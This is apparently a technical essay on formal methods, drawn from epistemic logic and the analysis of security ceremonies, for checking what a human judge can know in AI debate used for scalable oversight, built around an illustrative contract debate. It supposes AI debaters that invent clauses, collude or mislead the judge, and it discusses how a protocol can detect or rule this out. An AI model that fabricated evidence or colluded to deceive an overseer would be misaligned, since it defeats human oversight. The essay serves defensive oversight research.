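- A run r is one possible history. It assigns a global state to every time m, and the pair (r, m) is called a point.
- The system R is the set of all runs that can occur.

Two points are indistinguishable to participant i, written (r, m) ~ᵢ (r′, m′), if i has the same local state at both. Writing Kᵢφ for "i knows φ", the definition is:

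Kᵢφ is true at (r, m) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of R with (r′, m′) ~ᵢ (r, m).

Every point is indistinguishable from itself, so only true facts can be known. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) give the example of a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light can fail, a driver who sees that it is off doesn't know there is enough fluid, even when there is.

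### Four runs of the contract debate

The following illustration reduces the supply contract to four runs. In each, debater B shows the judge a clause 31 that requires notice of price changes, and debater A denies that notice is required.

| Run | The contract | What the judge sees | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains clause 31, and nothing overrides it | Clause 31, with no quotation from A | Yes |
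| 2 | Contains no such clause, because B made it up | Clause 31, with no quotation from A | No |
| 3 | Contains clause 31 and a schedule that overrides it, which A has missed | Clause 31, with no quotation from A | No |
| 4 | Same as in run 3, but A has found the schedule | Clause 31, then the schedule | No |

In run 2, A has nothing to quote because no quotation can show that a clause is missing.

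Suppose run 1 is what actually happens, and let n stand for "notice is required". The judge sees the same thing in runs 1, 2 and 3, and n is false in two of them. So the judge doesn't know n, although n is true and B has argued honestly.

If software lets debaters display only verbatim text from the contract, run 2 is removed from R. The judge then knows that clause 31 is in the contract, because this is true in both run 1 and run 3, but still doesn't know n. Removing run 3 as well requires assuming that A would find and quote any overriding clause. Run 1 is then the only run that fits what the judge sees, so K_J n is true.

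The text on the judge's screen stayed the same throughout, and only the set of possible runs changed. A knowledge assumption is therefore a restriction on that set, such as "R contains no run in which a displayed quotation differs from the contract". Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation*, note more generally that changing a protocol can change what a participant knows, because it changes the set of runs. Fisher and Immerman (1985), in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems*, found that considering only certain sets of global states produces notions of knowledge with fundamentally different properties.

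A run deleted from the model can still happen. If a developer deletes run 3 but A sometimes misses schedules, the judge knows n in the model but is sometimes wrong in practice. The developer has to enforce each restriction, as the quotation software does, or test it, for example by hiding overriding clauses in trial contracts and counting how many A finds.

The definition also assumes that the judge knows which runs are possible. A judge who has never heard of the quotation software still counts as knowing that quotations are genuine, because R contains no run with a false quotation. Pacuit and Simon, in *Reasoning with Protocols under Imperfect Information*, note that such models typically assume a fixed protocol that all participants have agreed to follow and that is common knowledge among them. To describe a judge who doesn't know about the software, the developer would have to put run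 2 back as a run the judge can't rule out, even if the software makes it impossible.

### Common knowledge

The assumption about A involves knowledge about knowledge. A will quote the overriding schedule only if A expects the judge to count it against B. If A believes that this judge ignores schedules, A may use its turn for something else, and the lack of a quotation then provides no evidence. To rule out run 3, the judge must know that A knows that the judge will count the schedule.

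If Eφ means "everyone in the group knows φ", then φ is common knowledge when Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on are all true. In terms of runs, φ must be true at every point reachable from the present one in any number of steps, where each step goes to a point that some member of the group can't distinguish from the previous one.

Sending everyone the rules is not enough for this. Suppose an organiser emails the rules separately to two human debaters, and either email may get lost. A debater who receives the email knows the rules but doesn't know whether the other debater does. A confirmation adds one level of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know whether it arrived, and further confirmations have the same problem. Reading the rules aloud to both debaters together avoids this problem. The generals problem, in which two generals try to agree on a time to attack by sending messengers who may not get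 through, has the same structure. Pacuit and Simon cite it as an important example of epistemic reasoning about protocols.

### Programs that depend on knowledge

Knowledge-based programs let a protocol designer state directly how actions should depend on knowledge. For the judge, one might write:

if K_J n, then accept B's claim, else ask another question.

*The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) lists earlier applications of this format to reliable message transmission, fault-tolerant agreement and robot motion planning. Its advantage is that it specifies what a participant must know before acting, regardless of how the participant comes to know it.

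Nobody can run such a program as it stands, because whether K_J n is true depends on runs other than the actual one. The designer has to replace K_J n with a test of the judge's local state that gives the same result. In an example from Huang and van der Meyden, two robots move towards each other on a track with positions 0 to 10 and have to meet at position 2 or beyond, but each has only a noisy position sensor. If the sensor is never off by more than one, the designer can replace "I know I have reached position 2" with "my sensor reads 3 or more" for the robot that starts at 0. For the judge, if only runs 1 and 4 are possible, the designer can replace K_J n with "clause 31 is on the screen and A has quoted nothing against it".

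The test can use only what the participant can observe. Pacuit and Simon distinguish protocols that are physically possible to follow from those that a participant can knowingly follow. In one of their examples, an agent must do either a and then c, or b and then d, but after the first action she can't tell which position she is in, so she could take the right second action only by luck. Similarly, a judge who can't see the contract could follow the instruction "Accept genuine quotations and reject invented ones" only by luck.

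A suitable test may not exist, because what participants know depends on the possible runs, and those depend on what the participants do, which depends on what they know. For example, suppose a contract debate has no quotation software. The judge accepts a quotation exactly when the judge knows it is genuine. When B has no real quotation, it invents one exactly when it knows the judge will accept it. Neither a rule of accepting quotations nor a rule of rejecting them is consistent with this program. If the rule is to accept quotations, B invents some, so the judge doesn't know they are genuine and should reject them. If the rule is to reject quotations, B never invents any, so the judge knows every quotation is genuine and should accept them.

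Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden note that a knowledge-based program can have no implementation, one or many. If participants remember everything they have observed and the program tests only their knowledge of the present, exactly one pattern of behaviour implements it. The illustration doesn't meet this condition because B's test concerns what the judge will do later. The illustration also shows why a developer shouldn't remove a check on quotations just because the records contain no false ones, since the check may be preventing them.

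Even deciding whether an implementation exists is intractable in general, according to Huang and van der Meyden. They study a more lenient version, in which a test only has to be sufficient for knowledge. This version always has an implementation, but it may be a useless one, such as a judge who never accepts anything.

### Checking a protocol by machine

A model checker is a program that determines whether a formal model of a system meets a specification. Epistemic model checkers also accept specifications about knowledge. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden used one called MCK to find implementations of knowledge-based programs. The user guesses a test that might match the knowledge condition, and the checker looks for a run in which the two differ. The user uses that run to improve the guess and repeats the process until the checker finds no difference.

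They applied this to the dining cryptographers protocol. Three cryptographers at a restaurant want to find out whether one of them has paid the bill, without revealing who. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they see are the same or different, except that someone who has paid announces the opposite. The number of "different" announcements is odd exactly when one of them has paid.

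A participant can broadcast a message anonymously over repeated rounds of the procedure by reversing their announcement for every 1 in the message. But messages can collide. If two participants reverse their announcements in the same round, the reversals cancel out. If all three do, the total is odd, and each of them sees what a lone sender would see.

The earlier literature generally described this protocol only as one for anonymous broadcast and gave no formal specification. Model checking revealed that the protocol can finish without a sender being sure that the message got through, though the sender may consider it highly likely. It also revealed unexpected situations in which participants can tell whether there was a collision. The exact conditions depend on assumptions about how many participants want to send. "The message gets through" and "the sender knows that the message got through"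 are therefore different requirements, and the informal description did not specify which one applied.

In the contract example, a checker could test whether a judge who sees clause 31 but no quotation from A, and accepts B's claim, always knows that notice is required. It would find that the judge in run 1 doesn't know this, because run 2 looks the same to the judge. After the developer added the quotation software, the checker would find run 3. But it could never find a run that the developer had left out of the model, such as one in which A and B collude.

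### What a verifier learns from a proof

Epistemic logic can also state what a verifier should not learn. An interactive proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the claim is true. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains this with a prover, Merlin, who wants to convince Arthur that two networks differ in structure, not just in their labels. Arthur secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks Merlin which it was. If the two have the same structure, Merlin can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Merlin only tells Arthur which network Arthur picked, which Arthur already knew.

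The proof can persuade Arthur only as far as he believes that Merlin cannot do certain things, such as see which network Arthur picked. In the four-run illustration, Arthur has to exclude the runs in which Merlin sees his choice, and he cannot do this mathematically.

Arthur also can't exclude the runs in which Merlin guesses correctly every time, so under the standard definition he never knows the claim. In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) introduced "practical knowledge", which suits verifiers with limited computing time and a small chance of error. They used it to define interactive proofs and to show that in a zero-knowledge proof, the prover gives away no knowledge of any fact beyond the claim being proved. They left open whether there is an epistemic formula that holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009)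 found one in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*.

*A logic of interactive proofs* (2021) explains that, under the usual definition, a protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge if some efficient machine can generate transcripts indistinguishable from real ones. This definition doesn't mention knowledge, but if the verifier could have produced such a transcript without the prover, the verifier can't learn any secrets from the real one.

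In *Toward Dynamic Epistemic Verification of Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, Costa and Perini Brogi (2024) write out the requirements for a small protocol. A verifier V owns two secret keys, k₁ and k₂. A prover P has obtained one of them and wants to warn V without revealing which.

1. V encrypts the same random message with each key and sends P both results, along with a fingerprint of the message.
2. P checks that both contain the same message. Otherwise V could send two different messages and learn from the reply which key P has.
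3. P decrypts one of them and sends the message back.

Let h₁ and h₂ stand for "P has k₁" and "P has k₂". After the exchange, the following should be true:

- K_V(h₁ ∨ h₂): V knows that P has one of the keys.
- ¬K_V h₁ ∧ ¬K_V h₂: V doesn't know that P has k₁ and doesn't know that P has k₂.

Both can be true because V has ruled out only the possibility that P has neither key. Costa and Perini Brogi prove that the protocol meets these requirements in a single exchange between honest participants.

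For debate, a developer could similarly list facts that the judge may learn and facts that the judge shouldn't. Full zero knowledge would be too strict, because the judge has to read some of the contract. The formulas wouldn't cover every side effect, though. A debater who makes a fair supplier look predatory gives the judge a false belief, and K applies only to truths.

### An operator who couldn't have known

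Moses and Shamo applied the runs-and-systems model to people who supervise machines. Their case study is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then corrected it so quickly that the machine didn't register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine used the old ones.

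The operator sees "ready to treat" both in runs where the machine processes the correction and in runs where it doesn't, but the machine is ready only in the first kind. So even when the machine is ready, the operator doesn't know that it is. Training or care couldn't have helped, because the operator had no information that distinguished the two kinds of run. Moses and Shamo show that an indicator of whether the machine has processed the data would remove the problem.

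They propose two conditions for a supervisor's knowledge to be satisfactory. The first, soundness, is that everything the supervisor concludes is true. (The soundness of a protocol means something different.) The second, adequacy, is that whenever the system is in an unacceptable state, the supervisor knows it. In another example, an aircraft has a single indicator that shows whether the wheels are up. When it shows that they aren't, the pilot can't tell whether they are locked down for landing or still moving, so the pilot's knowledge is inadequate.

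In the first version of the contract debate, the judge is in the same position as the Therac-25 operator, because the screen looks the same whether clause 31 is real or invented. None of these works analyses debate or recursive oversight.

### Knowing every consequence

The main objection to this definition of knowledge is that it makes people logically omniscient. If a fact follows from what a person knows, it is true in every run the person can't rule out, so the person counts as knowing it too. Moses and Shamo cite the remark that, with unlimited reasoning, a chess player would know the outcome of a match right after the first move.

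This is a serious problem for scalable oversight, where the overseer often has the relevant information but can't work out what follows from it. Under the definition, a judge who has read the whole contract knows everything that follows from its wording, and a judge who sees a huge number knows whether it is prime. Two judges with the same text also have the same knowledge under it, even if one is a contract lawyer and the other has never read a contract before.

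Moses and Shamo therefore define a second, bounded kind of knowledge, written K̂, which a person reaches in three stages:

1. Explicit knowledge is what the interface displays.
2. Automatic knowledge adds conclusions that take almost no effort, such as which of two displayed numbers is larger.
3. The person then applies a fixed list of inferences, once. The results can't serve as premises for further inferences.

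In the contract debate, suppose the judge sees clauses 1 and 31. A judge who automatically recognises that a price change alters the "commercial terms" needs only one inference to conclude that clause 31 applies to the change. If recognising this takes an inference of its own, the judge runs out of steps before reaching that conclusion. The protocol could help by having the judge confirm that a price change alters the commercial terms and then displaying this on the screen, where it becomes explicit knowledge for the next inference. This is one reason for a debate to proceed in small steps.

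The definition of K̂ allows the list to contain false inferences and the display to show false information, so K̂ can describe a person who is wrong. Unlike the belief models of Lang and Forré, it doesn't describe what a particular evaluator believes the AI did. Moses and Shamo leave a fuller treatment of belief to future work.

They prove that if the supervisor's knowledge is sound, then K̂φ implies Kφ. So if a perfect reasoner couldn't know something from the judge's screen, no real judge can know it either, whatever their training. It is therefore safe to assume logical omniscience when the aim is to show that a design is inadequate. But a purchasing manager may not know that notice is required, even if a perfect reasoner does.

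Algorithmic knowledge, which Fagin and colleagues cover in their textbook, is a more general reply to the objection. Each participant i has an algorithm Aᵢ, which takes a statement φ and i's local state and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The participant algorithmically knows φ, written Xᵢφ, if Aᵢ returns "yes". A sound algorithm returns "yes" only when Kᵢφ is true. The lawyer and the novice reading the same text can differ in what they algorithmically know, because they have different algorithms.

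A protocol designer can then state two requirements for the contract. K_J n requires that what the judge sees be enough to settle the question, which the designer can prove from a model of the protocol. X_J n requires that this judge reach the answer, which the designer must test in experiments with people. The human-judgement oracle in doubly-efficient debate resembles A_J, since both return an answer based on the text the person sees. Requiring A_J to be sound is a stricter version of the "good human input" assumption, because it allows no wrong "yes" answers.

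Nobody can write down A_J for a real person. The basic form of the algorithm also always gives the same answer to the same text, but people make slips, so Zhang and colleagues use a probability, the execution reliability c.

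## Modelling the human as part of the protocol

Epistemic logic can express what a judge must know before accepting a claim, but the designer of a debate must also specify where the judge gets that knowledge and what the judge does with it. Security researchers face a similar task when they analyse how people log in to a bank or vote online. A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, such as the rules that browsers and websites use to encrypt their connection. Most analyses of these protocols cover only the computers and assume that people do what the designers expect.

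In 2007, Carl Ellison proposed analysing the whole ceremony, which includes the people, the screens they read, their conversations and any data-carrying objects they hand over. In *X-Men*, Sempreboni and Viganò (2020) quote his remark that "what is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony". Out-of-band means outside the protocol's own messages, such as when one person tells another a password by phone.

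*A Proposed Framework for Analysing Security Ceremonies* (Carlos, Martina and colleagues, 2012) uses web certificates to show why the human should be modelled as part of the protocol. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Proofs that web connections are secure assume that the browser already has the key of a trusted authority that vouches for the certificate. When a browser can't trace a certificate to such an authority, it usually lets the user accept it anyway. An attacker can then present their own certificate, and a user who accepts it gets an encrypted connection to the attacker. The proof is still correct, but security now depends on the user deciding correctly whether to accept the certificate. The paper cites research suggesting that users can't do this reliably.

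The human-judgement oracle in theorems about debate hides a similar assumption about the judge.

### Writing down what a person knows

Carlos and colleagues started from a method that represents a protocol as the set of all its possible traces. A trace is a list of events, much like a run in the runs-and-systems model. They added a new type of participant, the human, and new kinds of event:

- Says, Gets and Notes, from the original method, cover messages between computers and information that a computer obtains in some other way.
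- Displays and Inputs cover a computer showing a message to a person and a person entering one.
- Tells, Hears and Keeps cover conversations between people and information that a person obtains outside the ceremony. Carlos and colleagues included Keeps because they believe that no description can cover everything.

A function called "knows" goes through a trace and collects what each participant has learned. When a person types a password, for example, the function adds the password to what the computer knows. But Carlos and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet add anything to what a person knows. In the contract debate, the trace would show that the software displayed clause 31 to the judge, but the function wouldn't add the clause's contents to what the judge knows. The researchers proved more than 80 technical lemmas about their definitions and left the analysis of actual ceremonies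 for later.

Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, record a person's knowledge in much the same way as a computer's. Their description of a protocol starts by declaring what each participant knows. One of their examples is MP-Auth, a protocol for logging in to a server with the help of a personal device such as a phone. The declaration for the human H is

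H : knows(D, P, S, pw, idH, idS).

The human H knows the names of the device D, the computer P and the server S, a password, the human's identifier idH, and the server's identifier. Each participant has a role script, which lists in order the events that the participant should carry out. H tells the computer which server to contact, sees the server's identifier on the device, enters the password and idH on the device, and then sees a message that the login succeeded.

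While the protocol runs, an agent state AgSt(H, step, kn) records which step H has reached and everything H knows at that point (kn). Each message that H receives adds to kn. The judge in the contract debate could have a state of the same form, with clause 31 added to kn when the software displays it.

An earlier paper, *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015), sets out what such a person can do. People can send, receive and compare messages, join them, take them apart and make up random values, but they can't encrypt anything without a device. The model places no limit on their memory, though the paper's protocols never require a person to remember more than three values and the names of the other participants.

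### Four kinds of human

Basin, Radomirović and Schmid define a human error as any deviation from the role script, whatever the reason for it. They distinguish four kinds of human:

- An infallible human follows the script exactly. Protocol analyses usually assume this kind.
- A skilled human knows the script but can make a fixed number of mistakes, such as skipping a check.
- An untrained human doesn't know the script and may do anything, including whatever an attacker suggests.
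- A rule-based human doesn't know the script either, but always follows certain simple rules.

Their analysis covers all of these except skilled humans. In the model, an untrained human can store anything anyone sends them and pass on anything they know at any time. No protocol can keep a password secret if an untrained human knows it, because an attacker can ask them for it.

A rule removes all the traces in which the human breaks it, so it has the same form as a knowledge assumption in the runs-and-systems model. Every value carries a tag, such as "pw" for a password, which lets a rule refer to all values of one kind. Basin and colleagues define four rules:

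- NoTell: never send a value of this kind to anyone.
- NoTellExcept: send it only to one recipient, whom the human knows from the start, and only over a channel that an attacker can't read.
- NoGet: reject any message that contains it. This rule could stop people from following links to fake software updates.
- ICompare: whenever a message contains it, compare it with the value known from the start, and ignore the message if the two differ.

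These rules apply at all times rather than at one step, which makes them simpler to state and follow. A bank can't expect customers to know every step of a login procedure, but it can tell them never to reveal their password.

### Which protocols are safe with which people

Basin and colleagues analysed their protocols with Tamarin, a program that checks whether a model of a protocol has the properties it should. The model includes an attacker who controls the network. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) explains that Tamarin can produce either a proof that covers any number of participants or a counterexample that describes an attack. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) notes that it may also run forever without producing either, because the general problem is undecidable. Researchers have used Tamarin on 5G phone networks, the web encryption protocol TLS 1.3 and the payment card standard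 EMV.

The study compared six protocols for logging in with a phone or similar device. Basin and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the person's computer but not the device. They tested whether the server can verify that the person recently took part (entity authentication), and whether it can verify that an instruction, such as a bank transfer, came from that person (message authentication). Several of the protocols didn't specify how to send instructions, so the researchers added the necessary steps.

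| Protocol | The person took part in the login | The person sent the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cronto, Google 2-Step, one-time password by SMS | Guaranteed for any human | Guaranteed if the human compares the instruction |
| MP-Auth | Guaranteed if the human enters the password only on the device | Guaranteed only for an infallible human |
| Phoolproof | Not guaranteed for any human | Guaranteed for any human |
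| Sound-Proof | Not guaranteed for any human | Not guaranteed for any human |

For Phoolproof and Sound-Proof, the server can at least be sure that the person's device took part, even if the person is untrained.

With MP-Auth, an untrained human may type the password into the compromised computer, which lets the attacker log in. The NoTellExcept rule for passwords prevents this. Bank transfers are harder to protect. The device displays the transfer for the person to approve, but an untrained human presses OK without reading and so approves a transfer that the attacker made up. No combination of the four rules prevents this, because the person would have to know a rule about a particular step, namely not to press OK until the device has displayed the right transfer.

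Basin and colleagues therefore changed the protocol so that the device displays a new code next to the transfer and the person has to type in the code. This forces the person to look at the display, but an untrained human can still copy the code without reading the transfer. Tamarin proves that the protocol is secure if the person also follows the ICompare rule and checks the transfer against their own note of it. Phoolproof doesn't need any rule because the person enters the transfer on the device, which signs it.

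The login guarantee requires only that the person did something after the server began the session. If an attacker persuades the person to read out a code from a text message, the guarantee still holds because the person took part, even though the attacker is logging in.

A judge who approves a debater's summary of a contract is in a similar position to the customer who presses OK. The developer could make the judge type the number of the deciding clause, which would force the judge to find the clause but not to read it carefully. The more effective remedies don't carry over to debate because they depend on the customer knowing the right transfer in advance, while the judge doesn't know the right verdict and has no note to check against.

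### Generating mistakes automatically

Sempreboni and Viganò's tool, X-Men, takes a description of a ceremony and generates versions in which the person mistakenly skips an action, adds one, or replaces one message with another. Real systems sometimes respond to mistakes in ways that their specifications don't mention, so the tool also changes the other participants' role scripts to match each mistake. Tamarin then searches each version for attacks. Some of these attacks may be impossible in practice, because the real system doesn't respond as the modified script does.

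Sempreboni and Viganò tried this on the Oyster card, which passengers on the London Underground touch on a reader at the start and end of a journey. They described the procedure from their own experience as passengers and didn't include an attacker. The tool found that passengers can be charged wrongly if they forget to touch in, use different cards at the two ends, or touch two cards at once. An incomplete journey could cost between £8.00 and £19.80. Station posters already warned about these mistakes, but the tool derived them automatically.

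However, Tamarin found no attack for passengers who forget to touch out, even though this also leads to an incomplete journey. Sempreboni and Viganò describe the goal as touching in and out, but their formula only requires that a passenger who finishes the procedure touched in earlier, so a passenger who forgets to touch out can't violate it. A designer therefore has to check that the formula expresses the intended goal.

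Their second example was a known flaw in Google's single sign-on, which lets people use one account for several services. The system relies on a signed statement that someone has logged in. Google's version left out two of the statement's four parts, so a dishonest service could reuse it to pose as the user on another service. Sempreboni and Viganò treated the signer as a fallible human and generated 232 versions in which the signer sends only part of a message. These included Google's shortened statement, and Tamarin found the flaw. Modelling human mistakes can also reveal where software departs from its specification.

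*User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (Quamara and Viganò, 2025) added a fourth kind of mistake, disorder, in which the person performs actions in the wrong order. It analysed an AI receptionist kiosk for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. A visitor scans a QR code from their booking, clicks a link that the kiosk sends by email, and receives a second code that opens the turnstiles. In one generated version, the visitor scans the booking code again instead of clicking the link. The kiosk accepts this and continues, which violates the goal that visitors can get the second code only through the link. In another version, a visitor with two bookings scans both codes, and the kiosk may authenticate them twice.

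The results for skipped steps are unclear. According to the text, skipping a step leaves the procedure incomplete and so doesn't violate the goals, but the results table lists attacks for several skipped steps. The kiosk also talks to visitors through a language model, but the analysis gives it a fixed role script, so the analysis doesn't cover mistakes that the conversation might cause.

Mistakes that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. In *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies*, Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann (2022) studied deposit-return systems, which refund a deposit when people return an item. They defined four models of how users might threaten such a system, and some security properties failed when users could do everything in all four. To find out which threats mattered, they arranged the combinations of models (up to 16, including the one with no threat)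 in a lattice, with each combination above the smaller ones it includes, and checked them separately. The two systems in real use failed some of the properties, but a variant that Bella and colleagues designed met them all. *What Are the Threats?*, by Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues, gives a systematic method for listing all the threat models of a ceremony.

For the contract debate, a developer could check the protocol with a judge who skips definitions, one who stops too early, and one who does both. The analysis should also include software bugs. Quamara and Viganò list four cases, depending on whether the person makes mistakes and whether the software has bugs, but they analyse only human mistakes with working software. That analysis would miss a failure that requires both a human mistake and a bug.

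Most of these models treat communication as one participant sending a message and another receiving it. *Nothing is Out-of-Band* (Fila and Radomirović, 2024) allows any finite number of participants to interact in a single step, and demonstrates this with a Tamarin model of a short voting ceremony. Such a step could represent an organiser reading the rules aloud to two human debaters together, which would make the rules common knowledge.

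### A specification for the contract debate

A written specification lets people check the assumptions before anyone builds a formal model. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) proposes a format for specifying security protocols this way. Each specification lists the values participants start with, the checks they perform, the properties to prove, and the participants or secrets an attacker may compromise.

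The following specification is an illustration that adapts the notation of Basin and colleagues to the contract debate. It isn't a tested protocol. The participants are the judge J, the debaters A and B, and the quotation software Q. The judge's declared knowledge is

J : knows(A, B, Q, question, source, rewards).

Here, "source" is the fact that Q displays only verbatim text from the signed contract, and "rewards" is the fact that each debater gains by winning and loses if the other wins. The judge also follows four rules:

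- R1: Take the wording of the contract only from Q, never from a debater's argument.
- R2: Look up every defined term in a clause before relying on the clause.
- R3: Count an exposed flaw against a debater, but not an unanswered point.
- R4: Give a verdict only after both debaters have declined to add anything.

The debate has six steps:

1. J records a first answer and how confident they are in it.
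2. A debater gives Q the number of a clause, and Q displays the clause to J. The debater may add an argument.
3. J looks up the defined terms in the clause, using Q.
4. The other debater replies in the same way or declines to reply. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until both debaters decline.
5. J decides how the displayed clauses fit together.
6. J records a verdict and the clauses on which it depends.

| What the protocol assumes | Step | Form | Test | What fails without it |
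|---|---|---|---|---|
| J is at most 75 per cent confident in the first answer | 1 | Probability | Record J's confidence before the debate | Good evidence may not change J's mind |
| Q displays only genuine clauses | 2 | Fact | Try to make Q display altered clauses | B can win with an invented clause 31 |
| J takes the wording only from Q (R1) | 2 | Rule | Put false wording in arguments and count the judges who rely on it | J may believe a misquotation |
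| J looks up defined terms correctly (R2) | 3 | Probability | Use contracts for which the right definitions are known | J may not notice that clause 31 covers prices |
| J doesn't penalise unanswered points (R3) | 4 | Rule | Have an honest debater ignore an irrelevant point | A can win by making more points than B can answer |
| J knows how clauses 14 and 31 fit together | 5 | Probability, over similar questions | Compare purchasing managers' answers with those of contract lawyers | The verdict can be wrong even if every quotation is genuine |
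| A would quote an overriding clause if there were one | 6 | Probability | Hide such clauses in trial contracts and count how many A quotes | A's silence tells J nothing |
| J waits until both debaters have finished (R4) | 6 | Rule | Try to enter a verdict early | J may miss the reply that exposes a flaw |

The tests for the probabilities should include questions that trained debaters choose.

A designer can also check whether the judge has a way to learn each thing they are assumed to know in the table. *Knowledge Flow Analysis for Security Protocols* (Torlak, van Dijk and colleagues, 2018) lists three ways a participant can come to know a value: having it from the start, computing it from other values, or receiving it from someone else. The judge receives the clauses from Q and can work out from clause 1 that the price list is part of the commercial terms. But neither the contract nor the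 declared knowledge above covers how reliably A searches the contract. The organiser would have to measure how often A finds overriding clauses and add the result to what the judge knows from the start.

The rules resemble those of Basin and colleagues, with some changes. R1 is NoGet with an exception for Q. R2 requires the judge to compare text received during the debate, while ICompare only uses values known from the start. R4 is about a particular step, like the rule about pressing OK, so none of the four original rules can express it, but the software can enforce it by refusing early verdicts.

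We can test this design by mutating the judge's behaviour so that the judge skips clause 1, looks up clause 13 instead of clause 14, or gives a verdict before A has replied. In the last case, the judge could accept B's claim just before A quotes an overriding schedule, unless Q refuses early verdicts and makes the judge wait for A's reply.

Tamarin could check that whenever the judge relies on a clause, the contract contains that clause with the same wording. An untrained judge would violate this property by accepting wording from a debater's argument. A judge who follows R1 would satisfy it if the debaters can't alter what Q displays. But the property would also hold if no debate ever reached a verdict, so the developer would need to check separately that an honest debate can finish.

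### Understanding, persuasion and error rates

These symbolic models can show that a clause reached the judge unaltered, but not that the judge understood it. Basin and colleagues assume that the customer's note about a bank transfer reflects what the customer wants and that the customer will not misinterpret it. For the contract, a developer could add a rule by which a judge who sees clauses 14 and 31 concludes that notice is required. But the developer would then be assuming the answer to the question the judge is supposed to settle.

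The models also can't represent a judge who weighs arguments. An untrained judge may give any verdict that a debater suggests, so no debate can guarantee the right one. A rule-based judge never breaks a rule, however persuasive a debater is. Real people may know that they should rely only on Q and still believe a fluent misquotation. Their prior beliefs also affect what persuades them. Bella and Coles-Kemp point out in *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* that users' belief systems and cultural values affect how attackers can manipulate them.

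The models also don't include error rates. If a mistake leads to an attack, Tamarin can report the attack, but the result is the same whether one judge in a million makes the mistake or half of them do. In the models, skilled humans can make only a fixed number of mistakes, but this is neither an execution reliability nor a limit on the fraction of wrong answers. Quamara and Viganò chose not to use data on human errors because statistical results may not offer definitive guarantees. Their method can show which mistakes a design must prevent, but a developer with limited time also needs to know which ones people often make. Four of the eight assumptions in the specification above are probabilities, which only experiments can test.

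Basin and colleagues acknowledge that most people don't fit neatly into one of their categories. For example, someone may know only a few rules and sometimes forget one. Combining the skilled and rule-based approaches would be more realistic, but it would greatly increase the number of possible behaviours to check.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) notes that a symbolic proof also doesn't cover software faults or the use of a protocol in an unsuitable setting. Tamarin could prove that Q's messages reach the judge unaltered, even if a bug makes the real software cut off the last line of clause 31. The proof would still hold if a court would decide the dispute based on the two companies' earlier dealings, which the judge never sees.
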